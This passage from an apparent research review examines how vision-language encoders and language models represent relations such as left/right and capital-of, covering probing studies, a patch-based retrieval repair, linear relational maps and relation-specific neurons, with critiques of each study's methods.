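Simple shortcuts are a better baseline for those scores than the 50% expected from guessing. Always choosing the object lower in the frame would answer 85% of the camera questions correctly, and choosing the object nearer in the flat picture would answer 80% of the others correctly. Most of the models' errors were on questions where these shortcuts fail. On the 119 questions where the flat picture was misleading about which object was nearer to a third object, GPT-5.5 was right only about half the time. These questions may also be harder for other reasons, which Dan didn't adjust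 for. The models can judge distance from the camera without the height shortcut. In a small test with objects on pedestals, they got 15 or 16 out of 16 misleading items right.

The improvement also doesn't extend to every kind of model, since CLIP-style encoders still scored no better than chance on *CompoSET* in 2026. Systems that combine vision with a strong language model now seem to fail mostly when they have to compare sizes or distances across depth. The open reasoning models fail mostly at comparing several objects and applying one rule consistently.

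### Comparing a model's links with an encyclopedia's

The tests so far cover relations that are visible in a picture or grid. In *A Multi-Source Framework for Relational Validation*, Boudourides (2026) studies relations between ideas across a whole field. He treats ten specialist reference works as networks, with entries as points and cross-references as links between them. He then asks GPT-4 which other entries it would reference for each term, and compares the resulting links with those in the reference works. He concludes that language models have a "relational deficit", meaning that they recognise a field's concepts but fail to reproduce the relations among them.

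His main index runs from 0 to 1 and combines two scores. One summarises whether both networks link the same pairs of terms, and the other compares how many links each term has in the two networks. The index is their harmonic mean, 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), which stays low unless both scores are high. For the encyclopedia of hate groups, scores of 0.217 and 0.107 give an index of about 0.14.

The table also shows what share of GPT-4's links were in the reference work (precision) and what share of the reference work's links GPT-4 found (recall).

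| Subject of the reference work | Index | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate groups in America | 0.146 | 0.6507 | 0.0793 |
| Conspiracy theories in American history | 0.113 | 0.4321 | 0.0543 |
| Nonviolent action | 0.066 | 0.3456 | 0.0432 |
| Michel Foucault | 0.054 | 0.2345 | 0.0345 |
| Social and political movements | 0.047 | 0.2134 | 0.0213 |
| Cultural studies | 0.039 | 0.0987 | 0.0098 |
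| Lacanian psychoanalysis | 0.032 | 0.1234 | 0.0123 |
| Diversity and social justice | 0.009 | 0.0876 | 0.0087 |
| American social movements | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Roman recipes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These scores are very low, but they are weak evidence for a relational deficit. The method counts a link only if GPT-4's answer contains the exact title of another entry. If the title is "Civil Rights Movement, 1954–1968" and GPT-4 answers "the civil rights movement", the link doesn't count. This could explain why GPT-4 appears to know no links among American social movements. Boudourides attributes such complete failures to highly specialised subjects, but he describes this encyclopedia as a broad overview.

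The effect of this rule depends heavily on the prompt, which the paper describes in two ways. In one passage, GPT-4 receives a single term and must produce related entries itself, so it would need to guess the editors' titles. In another, the prompt lists all the entries and GPT-4 writes a description of the field. GPT-4 could then copy the exact titles from the list, so the low scores would be more informative.

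The scores also depend on how many links GPT-4 produced. Dividing recall by precision shows that, in the eight works with any matches, the method counted only 10% to 15% as many links as the editors had made. For hate groups the figure is 12%, so recall couldn't have exceeded 0.12 even if every link had been right. Asking for longer lists might have raised recall considerably. The part of the index that compares numbers of links doesn't check whether they are the same links, so five wrong links would count as full coverage of five cross-references.

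Editors add a cross-reference when they think readers would find it useful, and they leave out many true relations that seem obvious or minor. Two expert editors working on the same subject would disagree to some extent, and the study doesn't measure how much, so there is no way to know what score would count as good. The study also doesn't measure how well GPT-4 recognised the concepts, so it tests only half of the claim that models know concepts but not relations.

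The paper reports an average index of 0.062, but the ten values in its table average 0.051. Four of the eight non-zero precision values are runs of consecutive digits (0.1234, 0.2345, 0.3456 and 0.4321), which would be surprising in measured data. Boudourides has released neither the extracted networks nor GPT-4's answers, so other researchers can't check them.

Even if the numbers are right, they are for a model from 2023. A fairer test would give a current model the list of entries, accept synonyms, ask for as many links as the editors made, and compare how closely the model and a second human expert each agree with the editors.

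### Absent or merely unused

A model's outputs can overstate or understate what it represents about relations. Garg and Shani report models that score well above chance on compositional benchmarks even though their internal representations of captions preserve less about spatial relations than a word count does. A model that scores at chance may lack the relation, or it may encode the relation without using it to answer. The second was true of Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's encoders, which scored at chance on left and right even though a probe could read the difference from their image vectors.

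Dan found a less clear-cut case in Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model. On statements where the shortcut was wrong, excluding those about "closer", the model was right 51% of the time, which is no better than guessing. A probe trained on the model's activations at the point where it answers told true statements from false ones 66% of the time. But a classifier given only measurements from the picture did about as well, at 65%. The probe may therefore have computed the relation itself from measurements that the model had encoded but never combined.

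## Where relations are lost inside vision-language encoders

A vision-language encoder computes many vectors for a caption or an image and then pools them into one. A relation could be missing from the start, disappear during pooling, or survive in a form that the comparison between image and caption doesn't pick up. These problems need different fixes, but a benchmark score doesn't show which one occurred. Two studies from 2026 looked inside encoders to find where relations are lost. Garg and Shani studied mainly captions, and Mostajabdaveh and Zhou studied mainly images.

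### Editing one concept in a caption

Garg and Shani built the dataset CASP-VL from Visual Genome, a collection of about 108,000 photographs annotated with the objects in each one, their attributes and the relations between them. A program writes a caption from up to five of these relations, using sentences such as "A cup is on a table." It then writes a second caption with one colour or one spatial relation changed. CASP-VL contains 2,400 colour edits and 1,491 edits to spatial relations.

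The team trained a probe to name the colour or relation from a caption's vector, using only unedited captions. They then tested it on edited captions of other images. If the vector follows the change, a probe that answered "on" before the edit should answer "beneath" afterwards. Their score, Evaluation-Invariant Concept Stability (EICS), measures how often the probe gives the new label, minus the rate expected from guessing:

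EICS = P(the probe gives the new label for the edited caption) − 1/*C*

Here *C* is the number of possible labels. With 16 relations, guessing is right 6.25% of the time, so a probe that is right 13.25% of the time scores 0.07. The highest possible score is 0.94 for the relations and 0.92 for the 12 colours.

These results are for the last layer of CLIP's text encoder, averaged over five training/test splits of the images.

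| What the probe receives | Colour | Spatial relation |
|---|---|---|
| Word counts (bag of words) | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CLIP's pooled caption vector | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Average of all the word vectors | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Vectors of the edited word or phrase only | 0.92 | 0.93 |

CLIP's pooled vector kept nearly all the colour information that a word count contains, but less than a fifth of the spatial information. In one of the five divisions, the probe gave the same answer before and after 86% of the spatial edits, compared with 51% of the colour edits.

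### How much of the relation is really lost?

The low spatial score partly reflects caption length. A five-sentence caption can contain five relations, and nothing indicates which one the probe should predict, so even word counts score only 0.37. When Garg and Shani kept only the edited sentence, word counts reached the maximum of 0.94 and CLIP's pooled vector scored 0.49. Using the pooled vector, the probe picked the right relation from 16 options about 55% of the time, so the vector contains some information about the relation. It still kept only about half as much as the word counts did, compared with 98% for colour.

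Near-synonyms account for another part of the gap. A word count treats "under", "below" and "beneath" as different words, but a good encoder should give them similar vectors, which makes them harder for a probe to separate. When Garg and Shani gave such words a single label, CLIP's score on the full captions rose from 0.07 to 0.23, while the word count's rose only from 0.36 to 0.38, closing about half of the gap. They emphasise that a gap remains, but the size of the change suggests that their main figures overstate how much of the meaning is lost.

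The near-perfect score in the last row of the table is unsurprising, because the vector for "beneath" starts out as a representation of that word. Garg and Shani take the score to show only that the edited word can be identified at its own position. It doesn't show that the encoder has represented which object is beneath the other.

One test of how well CLIP keeps track of word order swapped the two objects in single-sentence captions, turning "cat on mat" into "mat on cat". A probe on CLIP's pooled vector told original captions from swapped ones with 57% accuracy, while word counts alone would give chance accuracy. Even this may overstate how well CLIP keeps track of word order, because the original captions usually describe the more plausible arrangement and the probe could have been detecting plausibility.

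Several other explanations for the gap did not hold up. A more flexible, nonlinear probe raised the spatial score only to 0.09, and wider versions of CLIP's text encoder did no better than the standard one. With short descriptions written by people, CLIP kept 97% of the word count's information about colour but 31% of its information about spatial relations.

The evidence is much weaker for other kinds of model. SigLIP, an encoder trained with a different objective, scored 0.04 on spatial relations. LLaVA-1.5, which connects an image encoder to a language model, scored 0.14 for colour and 0.12 for spatial relations, with no clear gap between them. Garg and Shani gave LLaVA the caption with a blank grey image and read its vector at the last position of the prompt. LLaVA can also use the vectors of earlier words when it answers, so it may be able to do more than a low score at this one position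 suggests. All of these models are several years old, and the study doesn't examine image vectors except in a small check of caption scores against photographs.

### Splitting an image vector with a mirror

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou distinguish two failures on the image side. In an access failure, the pooled image vector encodes the relation, but comparing that vector with captions doesn't reveal it. In a pooling failure, the vectors for individual image patches encode the relation, but pooling them loses it.

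They separate the two with the help of mirror images. A mirror swaps left and right and leaves the objects otherwise much the same. Write **z** for the vector of a photograph and **z**′ for the vector of its mirror image, and define

**z**⁺ = ½(**z** + **z**′) and **z**⁻ = ½(**z** − **z**′).

The photograph's vector is then **z**⁺ + **z**⁻, and the mirror image's vector is **z**⁺ − **z**⁻. For example, if **z** is (0.96, 0.28) and **z**′ is (0.96, −0.28), then **z**⁺ is (0.96, 0) and **z**⁻ is (0, 0.28).

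Linear probes and captions both score an image by taking the inner product of the image's vector with a fixed vector **w**. The photograph scores **w**·**z**⁺ + **w**·**z**⁻ and its mirror image scores **w**·**z**⁺ − **w**·**z**⁻. These scores differ by 2**w**·**z**⁻, so a caption about left and right can score the photograph higher than its mirror image only through **z**⁻, which Mostajabdaveh and Zhou call the flip-odd component.

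### A relation that captions don't reach

The ten encoders tested were five CLIP-style transformers trained on different data, three sizes of SigLIP 2, and two convolutional networks trained like CLIP. The photographs came from the What's Up benchmark and showed 103 pairs of objects. For each pair, one object was to the left of the other in one photograph and to the right in another.

A probe on the flip-odd component of the image vector could tell left from right with an accuracy of 0.77 to 0.99. A probe on the whole pooled vector did less well, at 0.65 to 0.94. The encoders' own caption scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.51.

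The caption scores needed a control because an encoder may prefer normal photographs to mirrored ones regardless of the caption. One encoder scored the original photograph above its mirror image 63% of the time when given the correct caption, and 62% of the time when given the opposite caption. The first figure alone would suggest that the encoder did better than chance, so Mostajabdaveh and Zhou counted only the difference between the two.

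The scores fail because of the directions of the vectors. Changing "left" to "right" in a caption moves its vector in one direction, and moving the object in the photograph moves the image vector in another. The two directions were almost perpendicular for all ten encoders, with a cosine of at most 0.08 in either sign. The team also worked out what accuracy this should produce. Suppose the image vectors for "left" and "right" scatter in the same way around two averages that differ by **d**, with covariance Σ. A caption pair whose vectors differ by **u** should then pick the right answer with probability

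Φ( **u**·**d** / (2√(**u**ᵀΣ**u**)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If **u** and **d** are perpendicular, the formula gives 0.5. Its predictions for left and right differed from the measured accuracies by 0.016 on average. The best possible direction would have given 0.935.

To test whether unusual wording could pick out the relation, the team searched a million captions for each encoder and tested the best pair on objects not used to choose it. Accuracy stayed near chance for nine encoders. For the tenth, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt-CLIP, the search found a garbled pair of captions that reached a median accuracy of 0.68. The information is therefore not strictly unreachable, but nobody would come across such a caption in normal use.

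The probe's success is weaker evidence about relations than it seems. In an appendix, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou report that the larger object (a chair, armchair or table) is always near the middle of the frame, and only the smaller one's position changes. Knowing which side of the frame the smaller object is on gives the right answer for 101 of the 102 pairs they could check, so a vector that recorded only "something small on the left" would be enough. The result shows that the pooled vector keeps the position of one object, but not that it records which of two objects is where.

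### Swapping two objects between the same positions

To remove this cue, the team pasted two cut-out objects onto a plain background and moved them around a fixed centre in steps of 90 degrees, keeping each object upright. This produced four images, with object A to the right of B, below it, to the left of it and above it. The "left" and "right" images differ only in that the two objects have swapped places. The team made 300 such sets.

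Whether the objects were side by side or one above the other could be determined from the pooled vector with an accuracy of at least 0.998, but which object was on which side could not. A linear probe scored between 0.46 and 0.59 on that second question, and more flexible classifiers did barely better. To check those classifiers, the team added an artificial signal of the same strength to the vectors, and the classifiers detected it at least 98% of the time.

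The patch vectors still contained the missing information. A calculation on them with no trained parameters identified the correct arrangement out of four with an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.99.

Cluttered photographs gave a similar result. On 1,224 left-right statements about everyday scenes, a probe on the pooled vector scored between 0.48 and 0.53, while guessing from the text alone would score 0.50. The patch calculation scored between 0.72 and 0.75 on a subset with common pairs of objects.

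| Images | Task (chance level) | Probe on the pooled vector | Calculation on the patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photographs in which one object moves | Left or right (0.5) | 0.77–0.99, flip-odd component | 0.89–0.99 |
| Cut-out objects that exchange positions | Four arrangements (0.25) | 0.48–0.51 | 0.81–0.99 |
| Cluttered photographs, common object pairs | Left or right (0.5) | 0.48–0.54 | 0.72–0.75 |

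On the task with four arrangements, a probe that could detect whether the objects were side by side but chose at random which was which would score 0.5, and a probe on the pooled vector scores almost exactly that. The access failure therefore appears only in photographs where the position of a single object is enough to determine the answer. When the encoder has to track two objects, or the scene is cluttered, the problem is pooling. The pooling failure probably matters more for practical uses such as image search.

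### What the two diagnoses imply for repair

Both studies find information in the separate vectors that the pooled vector largely lacks. Garg and Shani mostly test for which relation word a caption contains, while Mostajabdaveh and Zhou test for which object is on which side. The swapped captions are the closest counterpart to the swapped cut-outs, and in both tests the pooled vector contains little or nothing about which object is which.

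They also agree that caption vectors hardly move when the relation changes. In Garg and Shani's data, CLIP's vectors before and after a spatial edit had an average cosine similarity of 0.992. Mostajabdaveh and Zhou found values between 0.972 and 0.996 for "left" and "right" across their encoders. A small movement in the right direction would be enough, because choosing a caption depends only on which score is higher. A larger movement doesn't help by itself. SigLIP's caption vectors moved twice as far as CLIP's under spatial edits, but its EICS was lower.

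Mostajabdaveh and Zhou used the cut-out images to try to turn the caption vectors towards the matching direction in the images, which might be enough if access were the only problem. The attempt failed for every encoder. The left-right directions they obtained from the cut-outs didn't carry over to photographs, as one would expect if the pooled vectors of the cut-outs had already lost the relation. Changing a pooled vector can't restore information it doesn't contain, so a repair for the pooling failure has to use the patches.

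Garg and Shani suggest training with captions in the wrong order, or using a form of pooling that gives more weight to the relation word and its two objects. They tested neither. Plain averaging raised the spatial score from 0.49 to 0.70 for a single sentence but didn't help with long captions.

### Rebuilding left and right from the patches

For their repair, Mostajabdaveh and Zhou use the patch calculation from their tests, which they call a spatial moment. Each patch *j* has a vector **p**ⱼ and a horizontal position *x*ⱼ, from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right.

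1. For each image, the system multiplies every patch vector by its horizontal position and averages the results: **X** = (1/*N*) Σⱼ *x*ⱼ**p**ⱼ. It scales **X** to length one and stores it next to the ordinary image vector. It stores a second vector for vertical positions.
2. A query such as "a dog to the left of a sofa" is split into its two objects and the relation.
3. The system computes **X** · (**t**(sofa) − **t**(dog)), where **t** is the text vector for each object's name, and adds a weighted version of this to the ordinary score.

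The inner product of **X** with **t**(dog) adds up the positions of the patches, weighting each position by how well its patch matches "dog". Suppose this sum is −0.6, and the same calculation with **t**(sofa) gives 0.4. "Dog left of sofa" then scores 0.4 − (−0.6) = 1, and "sofa left of dog" scores −1.

The team tested this on 118,287 photographs. For each query, the competing images contained the same two kinds of object in the reverse arrangement. The ordinary scores ranked the correct image above a competitor 51% to 53% of the time, and the repair raised this to between 81% and 96%. When the correct image was ranked against 20 others, it came first 37% to 75% of the time with the repair, up from about 5%. The repair also worked for "above" and "below", with accuracies of 78% to 93%.

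This is strong evidence that the patches contain the positions of both objects. It isn't evidence that the encoder has learned the relation "left of", because the repair never uses the encoder's vector for those words. The designers supply the meaning of "left", and the encoder only has to find the dog and the sofa. An object detector that compared the centres of its two boxes did as well as the repair on clean photographs and about as well on cluttered ones. The spatial moment's advantage is that it fits into an ordinary search index, since each image still has one stored vector, though that vector is three times as long (twice with compression). It therefore shows a way around the impossibility results for CLIP-like spaces without giving up single vectors.

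A serious weakness of the method is that it has to split the query into its parts. When queries were worded freely, a simple parser recovered the two objects and the relation in only 37% of the left-right cases, and average accuracy fell from 87% to 63%. The method also made ordinary caption search slightly worse. On one standard set, the parser found a relation in 6.5% of captions, and for those captions the right image ranked first in 19% to 30% of searches, down from 29% to 53%. The method also assigns one location to each kind of object, so it can't reliably handle a picture with several dogs.

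### Does training on relations help?

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou tested whether models would learn left and right if more captions stated relations. They trained 24 CLIP-style models from scratch on about 374,000 images, varying the share of captions that stated a true relation from none to all. Average accuracy on left and right was 50% and didn't rise with that share. Even when every caption stated a relation, the vectors for "left" and "right" had a cosine similarity of 0.987. Models whose captions stated random relations did no worse.

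A more demanding experiment tested whether CLIP ignores arrangement because its training batches rarely contain the reversed case. The team added the mirror image of every photograph to the same batch, with "left" and "right" exchanged in its caption. Accuracy in three runs was between 47% and 53%, compared with 40% to 49% when the two versions were in different batches. The team had decided in advance to treat anything up to 55% as a failure. A probe could still read left and right from these models' image vectors with about 71% accuracy, so the vectors contained some information about position that the models didn't use when matching images to captions.

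An existing CLIP model scored 50.5% before fine-tuning. Three fine-tuned versions, each trained on 256,000 image-caption pairs, scored between 48.5% and 51.5%. One of them had learned its computer-generated training scenes almost perfectly, but this made no difference on photographs.

These are small experiments by the standards of CLIP's original training, and other researchers have had some success. According to Mostajabdaveh and Zhou, Nils Hoehing and colleagues raised accuracy on left and right from 49% to 56–57% by training CLIP on artificial scenes together with their swapped versions. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) trained small models from scratch on simple artificial scenes. These models learned the relation, and more variety in the training labels helped them apply it to new cases. Some attention heads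 in the image encoder came to favour the left or the right. This kind of training can therefore teach left and right to small models on simple scenes, but nobody has shown that it works as well for a large encoder and ordinary photographs.

The results look better on benchmarks that score outputs. NegCLIP is a version of CLIP that Yuksekgonul and colleagues fine-tuned on captions with altered word order. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) reports that it made substantial gains on the ARO benchmark with little harm to other abilities. But a model can do well on ARO by learning which captions sound odd. The side effects may also not always be small, since *Flow-CLIP* (2026) describes a method to counter the damage that such fine-tuning does to a model's existing representations.

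Larger models that generate text have made more progress on Winoground. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning* reports a group score of 54.8% for a version of Molmo-7B trained to prefer correct captions over deliberately confusing ones. Its own method reached 66.0% without retraining, far above any model in the original study but well below people. Giving a capable model help with a sentence's structure while the model is answering may therefore improve it at least as much as further training, although these scores come from different systems.

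Training can also raise scores without improving how a model handles relations. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) fine-tuned models with seven to eight billion parameters on deliberately confusing wrong answers. After controls for other explanations, including the order of the answer options, between 0% and 47% of the gain from spatial training remained unexplained, depending on the model, so at most about half of the gain could reflect better handling of relations. The gain carried over only weakly to true-or-false questions.

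Garg and Shani point out that nobody has tested whether these training methods raise EICS. Such a test would show whether the improved models keep more of the relation in their caption vectors or choose the right caption some other way.

### Do images and captions have the same structure?

Mostajabdaveh and Zhou's access failure involves one mismatch between images and captions, in the direction for left and right. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the mismatch is much more general. They compare how concepts relate to one another in image models and in text models.

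One way to compare an image model with a text model is to measure how similar two photographs are in the first and how similar their captions are in the second. Two photographs of city streets had a cosine similarity of 0.96 in an image model, but their captions, one about red buses and the other about an old building, had a similarity of 0.44 in a text model. For two photographs of small birds, the captions were similar (0.97) but the image vectors were very different (−0.06). Across a large set of photographs, the typical disagreement between an image model and a text model was about three times as large as between two models of the same kind.

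The other comparison uses analogies, such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". The analogy holds if the vector France − Paris + London is close to the vector for the UK. Gideoni and colleagues collected photographs for 746 concepts and tested 15,455 analogies. The right concept was among the ten nearest to the result in more than 75% of cases for text models, but in less than 45% for image models. This is partly because photographs don't show much of what makes a city a capital.

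They conclude that no linear map can translate between the two kinds of representation. Their theorem states that a linear map from one set of vectors to another exists exactly when every linear pattern in the first set also holds in the second, so the direction of the map matters. If image vectors lack some of the patterns in text vectors, no linear map from text to images exists. A map from images to text, which models like LLaVA use, requires only that the patterns in the image vectors also hold in text. The theorem also concerns exact patterns, while measured analogies are approximate. The findings therefore show that the structures differ, but they don't rule out a useful linear map from images to text.

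The team's training experiment gives stronger evidence about concepts than about relations. They trained a LLaVA model whose image encoder had learned only from labelled images, and removed every image-text pair that mentioned certain concepts, such as pizza. Both the image encoder and the language model had already learned these concepts, but the combined model often failed to connect what they had learned. It named the concepts in 21.5% of test images, compared with 87.3% when the pairs were included.

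To see whether the mismatch explains other failures, Gideoni and colleagues trained 37 LLaVA models with different image encoders. Models whose image and text representations agreed more closely did better on Winoground and three other tests of known weaknesses, but on a spatial reasoning benchmark the correlation was close to zero. General agreement between image and text representations may therefore do little for spatial relations. Gideoni and colleagues also acknowledge that their study doesn't show that improving the agreement would reduce any of these failures.

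### Models that answer questions about images

Models that generate answers don't have to compare one image vector with one caption vector, so they may represent relations differently from CLIP. Garg and Shani cite work by Raphaela Kang and colleagues, who found that such models attach objects' locations to the words for those objects. These location signals affected what the models treated as true, which is evidence that the models use the signals, not just that the signals can be decoded.

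*Why Far Looks Up* (2026) proposes axis coherence, a measure of how consistently a model represents a spatial direction. The researcher asks the model whether A is to the left or right of B in an image, then swaps A and B in the question, which reverses the correct answer. Subtracting the model's internal vector for one question from its vector for the other removes much of what the image contributes to both. The researcher repeats this for many images, flips the sign of the differences where necessary so that they should all point the same way, and calculates their average cosine similarity. This average is high if the swap moves the vector in a similar direction each time.

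High coherence could also arise more simply, if the consistent direction represents the answer word and not the arrangement of the objects. The vector comes from the end of the question, where the model may already be computing the answer, "left" or "right". Rewording the question so that the answers are "yes" and "no" would help separate the two explanations.

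## Relations inside language models

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. When it processes "The capital of France is", each layer computes a vector for every token, and the model turns the last token's final vector into a score for each possible next token. If the model has learned the relation "capital of", it should find Tokyo from Japan in much the same way as it finds Paris from France. If it doesn't, it may just have stored each country's capital separately.

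### From a country's vector to its capital

A linear relational embedding is a single map that takes any subject of a relation to its object. Alberto Paccanaro and Geoffrey Hinton proposed such maps around 2000, and Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, looked for them inside language models. They approximate the vector **o** from which the model predicts the object by

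**o** ≈ β*W* **s** + **b**,

where **s** is the subject's vector in an intermediate layer. The matrix *W* and the constant term **b** are the same for every subject of the relation. For "capital of", the procedure is as follows.

1. Take eight countries. For each one, write a prompt that lists the other seven with their capitals and then asks for the capital of this one.
2. Record **s** at the last token of the country's name, and **o** at the point where the model is about to answer.
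3. Calculate how much each number in **o** would change if each number in **s** changed slightly. The resulting table of slopes is called the Jacobian, *J*.
4. Average the eight Jacobians to get *W*, and average **o** − *J* **s** to get **b**.
5. Multiply *W* by a constant β, usually above 1, because the averaged slopes underestimate how much the output changes.

Unlike a probe, this map involves no training, so it can't learn the relation by itself.

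*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues, 2026) adjusts **b** to match β, which makes the map easier to interpret. The prediction for France is then the average output vector for the eight countries, plus β times a correction for how France differs from them. Suppose the average gives Rome a score of 5 and Paris a score of 4, and the correction subtracts 0.4 from Rome and adds 0.4 to Paris. With β = 1, Rome scores 4.6 and Paris 4.4, so the map predicts "Rome". With β = 3, Rome scores 3.8 and Paris 5.2, so it predicts "Paris".

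### How well the maps fit

Hernandez and colleagues score a map in two ways. LRE faithfulness is how often the map's top token matches the model's for new subjects, whether or not the model is right. The causality score tests whether the model uses the information the map captures. For example, GPT-J predicts "trumpet" for Miles Davis and "guitar" for Cat Stevens. The researchers invert the map to calculate what change to the vector for Miles Davis should produce "guitar", make that change, and check whether the model now predicts "guitar".

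"Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models" tested 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, a model from 2021, and found robust linear maps for 48% of them. For "company CEO", no method of building a linear map exceeded 6% faithfulness, the rate at which the map's predictions match the model's, although GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies. The maps mostly fit worst when the answers were names of people or companies. The model must handle these relations in some other way, perhaps through a more complicated computation or a separate record for each company.

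The two scores correlated strongly across relations (0.84) when the team chose the layer where the edits worked best, but not when they chose the layer with the highest LRE faithfulness. For the relations that the map fits well, the successful edits are good evidence that the model's answer depends on what the map describes.

The vector analogies that Gideoni and colleagues tested treat a relation as a constant vector added to any subject to get its object. This usually isn't enough in language models, where it gave much poorer predictions than the full map, which also multiplies the subject by a matrix. *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* (2025) found that multiplying by a matrix alone did nearly as well as the full map for relations between word forms.

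Trained probes also find many answers in the subject's vector. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) reports a mean reciprocal rank of 0.69 for facts about people and 0.44 for facts about films, using the best layer of each model. This score is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. In the paper's theory, a subject's vector contains the answers to many relations at once, and a linear map can extract each answer.

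### How much of the map belongs to the relation

If that theory is right, a good fit may reflect how the model represents the subject more than how it represents the relation. Rohweder and colleagues tested this on 28 relations in OLMo-3-7B. LRE faithfulness was 87.5% for a country's capital and 7.5% for a person's father.

A tool called the entity lens estimates what the model is likely to output about a subject after a neutral prompt such as "France is known for". The lens receives no information about the relation, but relations whose answers ranked high in its output tended to have high LRE faithfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.74. In six other models, the correlation ranged from 0.43 to 0.69.

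These results are correlational, and the lens fails at the extremes. The map does better than the lens predicts for a person's gender, probably because there are only two answers, and worse for a person's father, since nearly every answer is different.

A second experiment separated the two parts of the map. The team took 22 countries whose capital isn't their largest city and built one map for "capital" and another for "largest city". They then combined the constant term **b** from one map with the subject term β*W* **s** from the other. They did the same with athletes, using one map for the sport an athlete plays and another for the athlete's position. The table shows how many answers were correct.

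| Relation supplying the constant term | Subjects | With its own subject term | With the other relation's subject term | Constant term alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital city | 22 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Largest city | 22 | 12 | 8 | 0 |
| Position in sport | 24 | 19 | 21 | 7 |
| Sport | 24 | 22 | 21 | 6 |

Combining the constant term for "capital" with the subject term from "largest city" still produced 12 capitals. In these maps, the constant term therefore largely determines which relation the answer fits, and the subject term determines which subject it is about.

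This is direct evidence that the relation and the subject can be separated, but it covers only four relations, in two pairs, with each pair sharing the same subjects. The complete map also missed 10 of the 22 capitals, although the model itself got them all right. The constant term summarizes how the model behaves after several examples of the relation, so it need not correspond to anything stored in the model's weights.

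### First tokens and ambiguous names

Both LRE faithfulness and the entity lens check only the first token of an answer. Rohweder and colleagues found that this makes some results almost meaningless. When they asked OLMo which university a person attended, the first token of its answer was "University" for 54 of 91 people. A map that always predicted "University" would score 59% without representing who studied where. In 6 of the 47 relations in Hernandez and colleagues' dataset, more than a quarter of the distinct answers share their first token with another answer.

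The model may also misidentify the subject. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens gave "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. For the star "rho01 Cnc", it gave terms from machining, where CNC stands for computerised numerical control. In such cases, a model could apply the relation correctly and still give a wrong answer because it applied it to the wrong subject. The team recommends scoring complete answers and checking which entity the model associates with each name.

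### Relations applied to things that don't exist

A relation that works for any subject could also give an answer for a subject the model knows nothing about. In *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether linear relations make this more likely. They invented 200 subjects for each of 15 relations and asked four instruction-tuned models (Gemma-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B) about them. The right response was to decline, so any specific answer, such as placing the invented landmark Tedoso Hall in the United States, counted as a hallucination.

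They measured linearity by fitting a map for each relation on some real facts and testing it on others. The score is how much the map increases the cosine similarity between the subject's vector and the right object's vector. If the similarity is 0.02 without the map and 0.96 with it, the score is 0.94.

The more linear a relation was, the more often the models hallucinated. The correlation was between 0.58 and 0.84 in the four models, and 0.58 in a much larger Mistral model with 123 billion parameters. These figures are imprecise because they are based on only 15 relations. The approximate 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.58 is about 0.1 to 0.84.

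Linear relations also tend to have answers that are easier to guess. A model can answer any question about a landmark's country with "United States", but to name the CEO of an invented company it has to make up a person. Lu and colleagues found that simple statistics about the possible answers didn't fully explain the correlation between linearity and hallucination, though they acknowledge they couldn't rule out this kind of explanation. They also didn't intervene on the models, so the study doesn't show that linearity causes hallucination.

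Of the questions about real subjects that the models didn't decline, they answered a higher share correctly when the relation was linear. Their wrong answers on these relations were also more likely to be of the right type, such as naming the wrong country. One would expect this if the models had learned what type of answer each relation takes without learning every fact.

### Neurons for relations and neurons for concepts

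The maps describe how a model gets from subject to object, but they don't locate the relation in the network. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, looked for individual neurons that respond to a relation regardless of the subject. They used Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and 12 relations with more than 300 facts each.

For each relation, they collected questions that the model answered correctly, such as "The CEO of NVIDIA is?", and four times as many questions about other relations. For each neuron, they averaged its output over all the tokens in a question and ranked the questions by this average. A neuron scored well if questions about the relation ranked highest. They treated the 3,000 highest-scoring neurons as specific to the relation. The smaller model had about 836,000 candidates.

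The team then set the output of these neurons to zero and asked 50 questions about the same relation, with subjects that hadn't appeared before. Accuracy fell noticeably for most relations, while switching off 3,000 random neurons made little difference. Since the subjects were new, the neurons must matter for more than particular facts. Switching them off usually lowered accuracy in other languages too, so they aren't simply detectors for English words like "CEO".

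Relations differed in how much they depended on these neurons. Switching off 50 lowered accuracy on stars and their constellations from 80% to 50%. For people's occupations, accuracy was still about 20% after the team switched off 50,000. The neurons also seem to work together. The smaller model answered 103 questions correctly with the top 1,000 neurons switched off, but not with the top 3,000 switched off. Switching off the additional 2,000 alone affected only 25 of those answers.

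Some neurons served several relations. "Mother" and "father" shared 2,053 of their 3,000 neurons, though these relations also shared many subjects. "Occupation" and "position in sport" shared 297, compared with about 11 expected by chance. Switching off the neurons for one relation sometimes lowered accuracy on another and sometimes raised it.

Liu and colleagues used the same method to find neurons for 11 concepts, such as "company" and "landmark". To keep the relation from influencing the result, they used fragments like "Lincoln has a". In the 13-billion-parameter model, most of the neurons they identified belonged to a relation or to a concept, but not both. The overlaps mostly made sense. For example, the relation "company CEO" shared neurons with the concept "company", and "company headquarters" with "city".

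This suggests that the model represents relations and the concepts they connect largely separately. However, the separation may be partly due to the prompts, since the relation neurons came from full questions and the concept neurons from sentence fragments. The comparison also counts only shared neurons. A stronger test would be to switch off the neurons for "company" and check whether the model could still answer questions about CEOs.

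### Facts that work in only one direction

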